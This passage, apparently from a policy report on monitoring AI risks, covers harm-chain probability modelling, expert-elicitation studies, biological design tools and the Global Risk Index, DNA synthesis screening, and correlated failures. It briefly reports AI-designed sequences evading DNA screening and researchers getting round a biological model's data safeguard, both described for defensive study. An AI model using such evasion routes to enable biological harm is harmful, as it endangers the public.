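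STPA has two drawbacks for an international monitor. A diagram that includes every supplier, regulator and hospital in twenty countries would take a long time to draw. And *From Silos to Systems* notes that engineers have mostly used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. People don't agree on whether a social media feed that makes its users angrier is unsafe, so the analysts would have to settle that first.

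A monitor with few staff could do a quick search in both directions for every system on its list and save the formal methods for pathways that look serious. Fault trees are probably the best choice when the monitor is worried about a single point of failure, and STPA when it is worried that nobody would notice the harm.

### Multiplying along the chain

If every link must happen for the harm to occur, the probability of the harm is the product of the links' probabilities:

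P(harm) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃)

Here L₁ to L₄ are the links, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier links have happened.

Take the attack on the water company, with invented numbers:

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| Criminals use an agent to attack the company this year | 0.2 |
| The agent gets into the office computers, given an attack | 0.5 |
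| It reaches the pump controls, given that it is in the office computers | 0.1 |
| Staff fail to take over by hand in time, given that it has reached the controls | 0.3 |

The product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year, which is about once in 330 years.

Suppose each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four are double their true values, the true figure is 16 times lower, or about 0.02%. If all four are half their true values, it is 16 times higher, or 4.8%. The highest figure is 256 times the lowest, even though an estimate within a factor of two seems fairly good for a single link. If the four errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and a more typical error is a factor of four, which gives a range of about 0.08% to 1.2%.

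However, the errors are often related, and so are the links. Suppose half of the attackers have a strong agent, which gets into the office computers 90% of the time and from there reaches the pumps 18% of the time. The other half have a weak agent, with chances of 10% and 2%. The averages are still 50% and 10%, and multiplying them gives 5%. But the strong agent gets through both links 16.2% of the time and the weak one 0.2%, so the average chance of getting through both is actually 8.2%. It is higher than 5% because most of the attackers who reach the office computers have the strong agent, which raises the average chance of reaching the pumps from there to 16.4% rather than 10%. The yearly risk rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

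Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk assume their numbers are independent. They say this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Modelling the connections properly is a lot of work, since five numbers have 10 pairs that might be related and ten numbers have 45.

A chain also covers only one route to the harm. Criminals might reach the pumps through a supplier instead, and an analyst who leaves out that route will underestimate the total risk. The analyst also can't get a national figure by multiplying 0.3% by the number of water companies without knowing whether the companies share software that could fail everywhere at once.

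### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Nuclear and aviation engineers can often take failure rates from records. Few such records exist for AI, so since 2025 researchers have tried several ways to work without them.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear engineers use. Instead of giving exact probabilities, assessors place each risk in a band for likelihood and another for severity. Each band may span a factor of ten. Standard tables define each band, and assessors must record their assumptions and evidence. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The method covers many risks roughly instead of a few in detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a body that has to compare very different systems.

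Other researchers have asked experts for numerical estimates. Expert elicitation collects these estimates through a set procedure designed to limit bias. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. In the Delphi method, a common form of elicitation, experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

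The most detailed attempt so far concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated expected yearly losses as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per successful attack

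The researchers estimated each factor first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers with AI, to find the "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Because the factors multiply, small increases in each can greatly increase total losses. If AI leads to 20% more attackers, 20% more attempts per attacker, a 50% higher chance of success and 10% larger losses per successful attack, total losses rise to about 2.4 times their original level (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1).

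The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers, and nine took part. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve on a standard hacking test, and asked how each factor would change if attackers had that system. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert made up to 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Skilled forecasters then led an online discussion of the answers, and the experts gave a second set. Finally, a computer drew many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

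This takes weeks or months per scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

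In the models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, espionage by top-level attackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent fall came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for attackers without AI, and this alone lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which are also for AI systems that are now more than a year old.

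The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to apply to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Most of the testing has been on cyberattacks, which happen constantly, so the estimates can be compared with real incidents.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. If a new test shows that agents are better at one step, an analyst can update that step's probabilities and recalculate the rest. The diagram can show how steps depend on each other, but standard versions cannot contain loops, as when attackers change tactics because defenders did. It also needs many probabilities. An event with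 ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts directly about outcomes, rather than about each link in the pathway. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each of the repository's 24 subdomains that they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

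If governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
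| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The table's intervals show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the five is uncertain. A loss of $100 billion also counts as a "catastrophe" and is much easier to reach than a million deaths, so a 21% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths.

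The panel may also have been more worried than most. Some members nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own specialities. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, in one case with a threshold of around 800 million deaths.

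The 18 figures also cannot simply be combined, because the risks are probably correlated, since a single event could count under several headings. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the experts never estimated that combined chance.

### Are the numbers worse than none?

Critics can fairly object that such figures give false precision. The yearly risk of 0.3% in the water example looks like a measurement, but it rests on four made-up numbers. Insurers can check flood models against records of past floods, but nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophe this way because no such catastrophe has happened.

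Adding detail to a model may make the problem worse. Several workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' review doubted that complex models were worth building with such poor data, since a more detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" while depending on even more guesses. Experts can also make mistakes. In the ransomware study, one expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate a third as large, which would mean that AI made attackers much less effective. Only some of the experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, so some may have been overconfident and others underconfident. Using AI to simulate experts raises another concern, because an AI system is then helping to estimate how dangerous AI systems are.

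People who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, but without stating them. A body that spends most of its budget on chatbots and none on hospital software has already judged which is more dangerous, and that judgement is hard for outsiders to challenge. Giving numbers makes this easier. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of an agent reaching the pumps is 0.3 rather than 0.1, which would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.9%. The disagreement is then about how well the company separates its office computers from its pumps, which someone can check.

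Building a model can also show which step in a chain is hardest to complete. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* gives the example of finding one step of a cyberattack that almost nobody can complete without AI. A monitor could then watch for AI systems that can do that step, and worry less about AI improvements on other steps.

Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give different estimates of a risk's size but the same answer about which risk is larger or which remedy works best. This is a good point, though some of the people making it, including Murray and Wisakanto, build such models themselves. Matching answers are also weaker evidence if both models use the same experts or assumptions. A ranking is only reliable when the gaps are large. If two estimates could each be wrong by a factor of four, a monitor can't confidently rank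 a 0.9% risk above a 0.3% one, but it can rank a 30% risk above both. Analysts can test a ranking by changing each uncertain number in turn to see whether the order changes.

On balance, numerical estimates seem useful for deciding what to examine first and which link in a pathway to study. They are much weaker evidence that a risk is low enough to accept. Analysts can model only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals are more like a minimum. A monitor should therefore publish every estimate with its range and assumptions.

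### Ranking the pathways

A monitor will find more pathways than it can study, so it needs to rank them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* charts the survey results, plotting each risk by severity and likelihood. The Global Risk Index ranks biological tools. For pathways, a monitor should also consider whether anyone could reverse the harm and how much time there would be to act between the first clear sign and serious injury.

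The table shows how this could work. The numbers are invented, apart from the chatbot row, which uses the earlier illustration of one serious injury a year for every ten million users.

| Pathway | Chance per year | People killed or seriously injured if it happens | Expected number per year | Can anyone reverse it? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an engineered pathogen | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | No, it spreads by itself | Days |
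| Harmful chatbot conversations | Almost certain | 100 | 100 | Developers can correct the model | Months |
| Faulty prescription update | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | The supplier can undo it in an afternoon | Hours |
| Attack on a water company | 3 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | Staff can restore the supply in days | Hours |

One simple rule is to sort pathways by the expected number of victims, in bands that each cover a factor of ten. Within a band, irreversible pathways come first, then those that leave the least time to act. The pathogen and the chatbot have the same expected number of victims, but the pathogen goes first because nobody can recall it. "Reversible" here means that somebody can stop the harm from growing and restore what was lost, since no injury or death can be undone in any of the four cases.

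Adding up points for the four criteria would be quicker, but a good result on one criterion could offset a terrible result on another. The weights would also be hard to defend.

Not everyone will accept the rule, because it treats a tiny chance of a million victims as equal to a near certainty of a hundred, and many governments would worry more about the million. To address this, a monitor could keep on its list every pathway that falls in the highest severity band, however unlikely. It should also publish all the columns so a government with other priorities can make its own ranking.

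The time a response takes to put in place affects when to start it, as well as which harms to address first. If requiring staged software updates takes a year, a health ministry that waits for the first poisoned patient will act a year too late. With chatbots, the ministry can collect more cases first, although people will suffer while it does.

None of these criteria covers how easily anyone could reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts about this, though they note that decision-makers might want to focus on risks that are both severe and reducible with available tools. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce might call for a different approach, such as restricting the use of the technology. A monitor could add a column for how easily each risk can be reduced, but should probably leave it out of the ranking. Otherwise a severe risk could rank last because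 nobody has found a way to reduce it yet.

A monitor needs to keep using whatever rule it chooses, or it won't be able to tell whether the risks are growing. Before their survey began, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change was sensible, but if they had made it between two yearly surveys, the chance of catastrophe would have appeared to fall even if nothing else had changed. Adding a step to a chain can have the same effect. If next year's analysts add a fifth step to the water company's chain and give it a probability of 0.5, the estimate drops from 0.3% to 0.15% even though the company is no safer.

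The baseline for measuring uplift, which is what attackers can do without AI, may also shift. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become harder to measure as more attackers use AI undetected. A monitor should record today's baseline while it still can.

A fixed method will sometimes need to change, because new systems will create pathways that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The monitor can then apply the old and new methods to the same pathways for one year and publish both sets of results, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results came from the method.

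## Specialised biological tools

An engineered pathogen ranked first in the list above. A biological tool could, at worst, endanger many people even if only one person used it, whereas the prescription checker would do so only if hundreds of hospitals bought it. Biological tools are therefore the main case of narrow AI that might cause acute harm, although it is much less clear how likely anyone is to complete the pathway.

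Some biological tools predict things like what shape a protein will fold into or how a mutation will affect a virus. Others propose designs. A researcher who wants a protein that sticks to a tumour cell can describe the target, and the model suggests sequences that might work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used such models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which changes would help the virus escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone trying to make a virus that escapes immunity could use the same predictions.

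### Why methods for monitoring chatbots fit them badly

A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, but biological tools come from a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions. Halstead thinks this makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. Many of the tools also need only modest computing power and openly available data, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe (Zakaria, 2026). Export controls on advanced chips therefore do little to limit them, and thresholds based on training compute miss most of them.

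How developers release the tools matters even more. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it for every user overnight. When a university group posts a biological tool for anyone to download, people in other countries may have copies within hours, and the group cannot get them back. The last good chance to reduce the risk comes before release, when the only people who know about the tool may be its developers, their funder and perhaps a journal's reviewers.

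Safeguards designed for chatbots don't transfer easily to biological design tools. A chatbot can refuse a request because the request is in words, but a design tool may receive only a string of letters standing for a protein, with no sign of what the user wants it for. Design tools are also harder to test. An expert can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it would help an attacker, but often the only way to be sure that a designed sequence works is to make it. No responsible tester would make a dangerous one, so tests have to use harmless stand-ins, which leaves some doubt about whether a dangerous sequence would work.

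The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

Academic developers usually publish papers that describe how their tools work, what data they used and how well the tools performed. A monitoring body with no power to demand documents can therefore learn more about an open university tool than about a company's unreleased chatbot.

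### How the Global Risk Index works

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used this openness to build the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025. The index is a useful model for an international monitor because it starts with the whole field and narrows it to a short list. Zakaria describes the six steps involved.

The first was to define eight categories of tool. All of them have ordinary scientific uses:

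| Category | What scientists use such tools for |
|---|---|
| Protein engineering | Designing proteins for medicines or industry |
| Small biomolecule design | Proposing molecules that could become drugs |
| Viral vector design | Adapting viruses to carry gene therapies into cells |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Planning changes to genes, or writing longer stretches of DNA |
| Pathogen property prediction | Estimating how a mutation will change a germ's behaviour |
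| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Studying how germs and the body's cells affect each other |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predicting how the body will respond to a vaccine |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning experiments and running laboratory equipment |

The team then searched for tools in the scientific literature, asked experts for suggestions and ran some targeted searches. The published Index counts 1,107 tools, according to Chan and colleagues. (Zakaria's slides, from January 2026, give 1,131.)

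There were too many tools to assess in detail, so the third step was to make a shortlist. The researchers first picked out tools that might be among the most capable of their kind. From these they selected 57 to cover a variety of tasks, technical designs and capabilities that somebody might misuse.

In the fourth step, the team surveyed the tools, recording when and where developers had released them and mapping them onto a "risk chain" much like the harm pathways described earlier.

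In the fifth step, they scored each of the 57 tools on what it could contribute to causing harm (its misuse-relevant capabilities), and on how well developed it was and how easily an outsider could get it (its maturity and availability). Finally, they combined the scores into one rating for each tool.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools red, which indicates high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The team recommended no immediate action for the remaining 29, about half of the total.

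Eight of the 13 tools in the red group (61.5%) are fully open source, and 82.5% of all 57 finalists have at least one open-source component. The finalists come from 24 countries, and the wider set of 1,107 tools comes from 76. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

The best argument for doing this work internationally is probably that laboratories in many countries develop biological tools. A government that monitored only its own laboratories would see a small part of the field, and its citizens could still download tools developed elsewhere.

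### What the ratings can and cannot support

The share of dangerous tools in the whole field is probably much lower than the 23% rated red among the 57 assessed. The team chose those 57 from the more capable tools and aimed for variety, so they are not a random sample, and most tools were not capable enough to be considered. Applying the 23% to all 1,107 tools would give about 250 red tools, which is probably far too high.

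The open-source figure also needs care, because a tool's availability counts towards its rating, so open tools are more likely to be rated red. With only 13 red tools, a change in how one developer released its tool would also move the share by almost eight percentage points. A better clue is that the Index found no correlation, among these 57 tools, between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility. If developers routinely restricted access to their most dangerous tools, the more capable ones should be harder to get. However, a sample this small could miss a weak correlation.

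The scores depend on expert judgement, and experts may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. A monitor could measure this disagreement cheaply by having two teams in different countries score the same tools separately and publishing how often they agreed. If the teams disagreed on a third of the ratings, readers would know to give little weight to the difference between amber and red.

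The experts also assessed each tool from what was already known about it, and didn't try to misuse it. Papers tend to report what a tool does well on tests its developers chose, so it might perform worse for other users, or be able to do something its developers never tried. Zakaria treats the ratings as a way to choose which tools to examine more closely, and recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority ones. A red rating is a reason to investigate further, but is far from enough to show that the tool could help cause an epidemic.

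Combining the capability and availability scores into one can also hide how much a tool's score would rise if it became easier to obtain. Suppose one tool scores 5 out of 5 for capability but only 1 for availability, because its developer restricts access to a few partners, and another scores 3 for both. Both total 6, but the first would rise to 10 if somebody leaked it, while the second could reach at most 8 if it became easier to obtain. A monitor should keep both scores visible so that it knows which restricted tools need the best security.

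The rating also leaves out a tool's benefits. Zakaria recommends adding cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a tool and how. The best tool for designing a vaccine could easily be rated red, and a ministry that saw only the colour might cut research it should keep.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the Index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). There is good reason to withhold the list, since a ranking of the most dangerous tools, with directions to the open ones, would be an information hazard, meaning true information that creates a risk by spreading. But secrecy also means that a developer whose tool is rated red may never find out. Giving the full list to vetted reviewers in several countries, and telling each developer privately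 about its own tool, would avoid most of the harm from both publication and secrecy.

Careful scoring cannot stop the Index from going out of date. Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. If as many new leading tools appeared in the following 18 months, over half of a new shortlist could be tools that the Index did not cover.

### From a snapshot to an observatory

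RAND's answer is the Risk Index Observatory, begun in 2026, which is meant to keep the assessments up to date. RAND describes a process with three stages, parts of which are still plans:

1. Discovery. Automated web searches look for new biological tools soon after developers release them.
2. Triage. A language model specialised in the field reads each tool's technical description and makes a first estimate of its risk, so that staff know which tools to look at first.
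3. Expert review. Specialists assess the selected tools for their capabilities, how easy they are to get and how somebody could misuse them.

The results will feed a public website with summaries, alongside restricted dashboards for trusted governments.

Automation makes sense at the first two stages, because a person can't read every new paper in a field this size. But the language model could discard a dangerous tool, because it relies on developers' descriptions, and a developer who has not thought about misuse won't mention it. No expert would then see the tool, and nobody would learn of the mistake.

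Experts could estimate how often the triage rejects dangerous tools by checking a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the searches find 400 tools in a year, and the triage sends 60 to the experts and rejects 340. If the experts also examine 34 of the rejected tools and find one that is dangerous, a reasonable estimate is that the triage missed about ten. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because if 20 of the 340 were dangerous, a random sample of 34 would include none of them about one time in nine.

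RAND also plans a calculator for developers. A research group will enter its model's characteristics and how it plans to release the model, then receive a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. Some developers will surely adjust their answers to improve the estimate. The calculator still seems worth building because it is the only part of the observatory that can reach a group before it posts a tool that nobody can take back.

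### What the tools could not do in 2025

None of this shows that biological tools could cause a pandemic. The most careful official assessment of whether they could is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science. The assessment covers what AI adds to three harmful uses of biology, taken in order of difficulty.

The easiest task is designing molecules such as toxins. Tools available at the time could do this, but the committee expected any harm to be local because toxins don't spread from person to person. Making an existing pathogen more harmful is harder. Tools might predict some features related to this, but they performed poorly because the data were too sparse and the biology too complex. The hardest task is designing a new virus from scratch. No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no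 dataset that could be used to train one.

The committee based its findings on limited evidence, because the field has what the National Academies call "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks. It expected its findings to go out of date, so it recommended an "if–then" strategy. A model can learn only from data that exist, so a new dataset is an early sign of what models may soon be able to do. For example, if researchers establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of the diseases they cause, then assessors should test whether models can predict severity. If a model gains that ability, assessors look at the next step towards harm.

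Tracking the creation of large biological datasets is an attractive method for an international monitor. Assembling such a dataset takes years and usually requires a funder, so it is easier to notice than a small group training a model. However, data can also accumulate gradually in many places, with no single event to alert the monitor.

### Viruses designed by AI

The committee's third finding has since needed revising. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work by a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, that used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages. These are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers generated thousands of candidate genomes and built 285 of them, 16 of which produced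 working viruses.

The purpose was medical. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, and a mixture of phages could be harder for them to resist than a single phage. Mixtures of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage.

This result only partly overturns the 2025 finding. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that the team used the genome of a known phage as a template, and that their models had been trained on the genomes of more than two million others. Chan and colleagues describe the 16 phages as having substantially new sequences, but they also cite later work in which the same kind of model produced viable genomes only when these were close to known ones. Designing a small virus with abundant data also falls far short of designing one that could cause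 a human pandemic. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had designed a new human pathogen with AI and shown in a laboratory that it worked.

The result does support the committee's view that data come first. Phage genomes were plentiful, and the models learned to write them. The developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data to keep the models from learning about them. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whose commentary Kovac quotes, praise this safeguard but warn that further training could partly undo it. They say it is still an open question how easily, and how far, it could be undone. In one study that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers did get round this safeguard, but the resulting model had only modest ability at the task they tested.

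The phage study also shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. In one of the committee's examples, assessors should examine the risk of a new virus being used in weapons if a model could "predictably generate" one able to replicate. About 6% of the phage designs worked, and readers could disagree about whether that counts as "predictably". A monitor would do better to set a number in advance, such as one working design in 20, and say which kinds of virus count.

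### Checking orders for DNA

A biological design does no harm until somebody makes it. Most researchers order their DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins before making the DNA. This check, called synthesis screening, applies regardless of which AI tool produced the design.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could get past the screening tools then in use because the sequences looked different from the dangerous originals but probably kept their function. Developers updated the tools in response.

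The following year, a new test examined four of the updated tools. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of them detected AI-altered sequences robustly without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US screening framework. The other two improved after upgrades. Researchers found a weakness, the people who could fix it did so, and somebody checked the repair, which is an encouraging example of how monitoring should work. But the test covered altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. Tools that look for resemblance to known threats may miss a protein that resembles none of them, and Horvitz calls for new approaches before designs diverge that far.

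One idea is to put a hidden watermark in AI-generated designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind proof of concept that does this for proteins without spoiling their function. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.) A watermark could help a DNA company trace an unfamiliar order to a responsible developer. The lack of one wouldn't show that an order was safe, since someone with bad intentions would choose a tool that doesn't add watermarks.

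Better software also doesn't help where companies don't have to screen. On November 5, 2026, the White House released a national policy requiring everyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The policy doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to cover them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

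These policies mostly do not regulate the tools themselves. The screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological tools. A separate US policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, including those that begin with a computer design, but does not prohibit purely computational work unless a party such as a country of concern is involved. Regulating laboratory work but not software may well be right, but it means that no regulator routinely examines what the software can do. The case for leaving this to existing authorities is therefore weak here, although it is strong for medical devices.

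### The obstacles in the laboratory

To turn a design into an outbreak, somebody has to obtain the materials, build the design, test whether it works and fix it when it doesn't. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't fully write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

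In the phage study, for example, a team of specialists had to build 285 viruses to find the 16 that worked, and no prediction made beforehand had separated those 16 from the other 269. A group without a good laboratory would have had the designs but no way of knowing which ones worked. Even a working virus is not necessarily dangerous, because a pandemic pathogen must combine several traits, each of which is difficult to design and dangerous to test.

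A sceptic can therefore argue that biological tools improve a step that was never the main obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a group trying to create a new pathogen has a 10% chance of getting a workable design and, if it gets one, a 1% chance of making it successfully. Its overall chance is 0.1%. A tool that raises the chance of a workable design to 90% makes the overall chance nine times higher, but still only 0.9%.

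The sceptic's argument depends on the chance of making the pathogen staying low. If automated laboratories raised that chance to 20%, the group would succeed 2% of the time without the design tool and 18% of the time with it. The tool would then add 16 percentage points to the risk, compared with less than one in the earlier example, even though it multiplies the risk by nine in both cases. The National Academies single out automated laboratories for this reason, noting that they could lower the barriers to building and testing. Anyone monitoring biological tools ought to watch laboratory equipment as well, and probably the AI agents that could operate both.

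Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This is limited evidence about specialised biological tools, because the experts were judging AI in general. Their main worry was that AI would help less skilled people, who are the least likely to manage a specialised tool on their own. Some experts prefer specialised tools to agents because the tools are more predictable.

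For now, the people best placed to misuse a biological tool are those who already have training and a laboratory. They are far fewer than chatbot users, and most have no wish to hurt anyone, so the yearly probability of a catastrophe from such misuse is probably low. The risk still deserves attention because a single success could kill a million people and most of the tools are free to download. A monitor could reasonably give biological tools a small permanent team, have it repeat the Index's scoring every few months, and expand it if automated laboratories start to let untrained people do work they now fail at.

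## Narrow systems already in wide use

Most narrow systems, unlike biological tools, become dangerous only when many people or institutions depend on them. The danger may come from a model that many firms share, a recommender that spreads hatred, a bad rule that a government applies to everyone, or a warning system that leaves commanders too little time to think. Each of these has documented cases, although AI played a smaller part in most of them than people tend to assume.

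### When many systems fail together

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used an automated program, which was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by TraderPlanet.

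Trading volume usually rises in a panic, so this rule made the program sell fastest when buyers were most nervous. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 4,500. If volume doubled, the target would rise to 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume further. The program finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people and programs took the price into account, lasted more than five hours.

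Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion. Prices recovered almost as quickly, partly because the futures exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

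The fund's program followed one fixed rule that a person had chosen and learned nothing, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry doubted that this sale caused the crash. American prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on a British trader who had placed huge fake orders. But whoever started it, simple programs reacting to one another were enough to make prices fall so fast.

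Systems from the same supplier can also fail together without reacting to one another. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected machines were less than 1% of Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. This was also an ordinary software error. A faulty update to a shared AI model, such as the prescription checker, might be harder to notice, because a model can give wrong answers without crashing.

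### The arithmetic of a shared model

A failure is correlated when many users suffer harm at once because their systems share a model, data source or supplier. Suppose ten electricity companies use AI to forecast demand, and each has a 1% chance of a severe error in a given year. The grid can cope with five such errors at once, but not six.

If the errors are independent, the chance that six particular companies all fail is 0.01^6, or one in a trillion. There are 210 ways to choose six companies out of ten, so the chance that any six fail is higher:

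P(six fail) = 210 × 0.01^6 × 0.99^4 ≈ 2 × 10^-10

The probability that exactly six companies fail independently is about 2 in 10 billion, and including the cases where seven or more fail hardly changes it. If all ten companies use one model and the error comes from the model, they all fail together with a probability of 1%, which makes the risk to the grid about 50 million times higher.

In both cases, one company fails every ten years on average. A regulator that inspected the companies one at a time would find a 1% risk at each and might see no reason to worry.

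Even a small shared dependency can greatly raise the chance that companies fail together. Suppose each company runs its own model, but all ten buy weather data from one supplier, and errors in those data account for a tenth of each company's 1% risk. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.1% a year, which is still five million times the independent figure.

A common measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. It is useful here but can mislead:

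| Who supplies the ten companies | Concentration index | Chance that at least six fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
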